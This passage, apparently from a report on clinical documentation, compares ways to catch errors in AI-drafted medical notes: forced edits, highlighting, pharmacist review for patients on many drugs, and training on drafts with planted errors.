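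A rule like the one in Taipei looks much less suitable. If software refused to accept an AI draft until the clinician had changed, say, 10% of it, clinicians would have to alter drafts that were already correct. A clinician in a hurry could also satisfy the rule by cutting a paragraph without reading the rest.

Highlighting draws attention to the few pasted sentences in a note the doctor mostly typed, but it would cover all of a note drafted by a model. Software could instead highlight only sentences flagged as doubtful, but its mistakes could mislead reviewers. In Lyell's prescribing experiment, students missed more dangerous orders with wrong alerts than with no alerts. Fox's best checkers missed most of the notes with omissions, so reviewers would see no warning on most incomplete drafts.

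The evidence is strongest for adding a second reader, at least for medications. A pharmacist who calls the patient's pharmacy can get information that neither the model nor the doctor had, such as a drug that nobody mentioned during the visit. A second doctor who reads only the draft would not have that information. Hospitals are unlikely to pay for a pharmacist to review every note, but they could reserve the review for patients who take many drugs, as Vasileff's team did.

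Training could be the easiest intervention to test properly. Grattan and colleagues' institution already uses simulated patients' records to train clinicians at several career stages, and they suggest building cases around the errors they found. The same cases could include AI drafts with planted errors. Trainers could measure the share of errors each clinician catches, train a randomly chosen half, and test everyone on new drafts several months later. They should report results for omissions separately, because the training in Skitka's flight simulation did not help students notice events that the system had not flagged.
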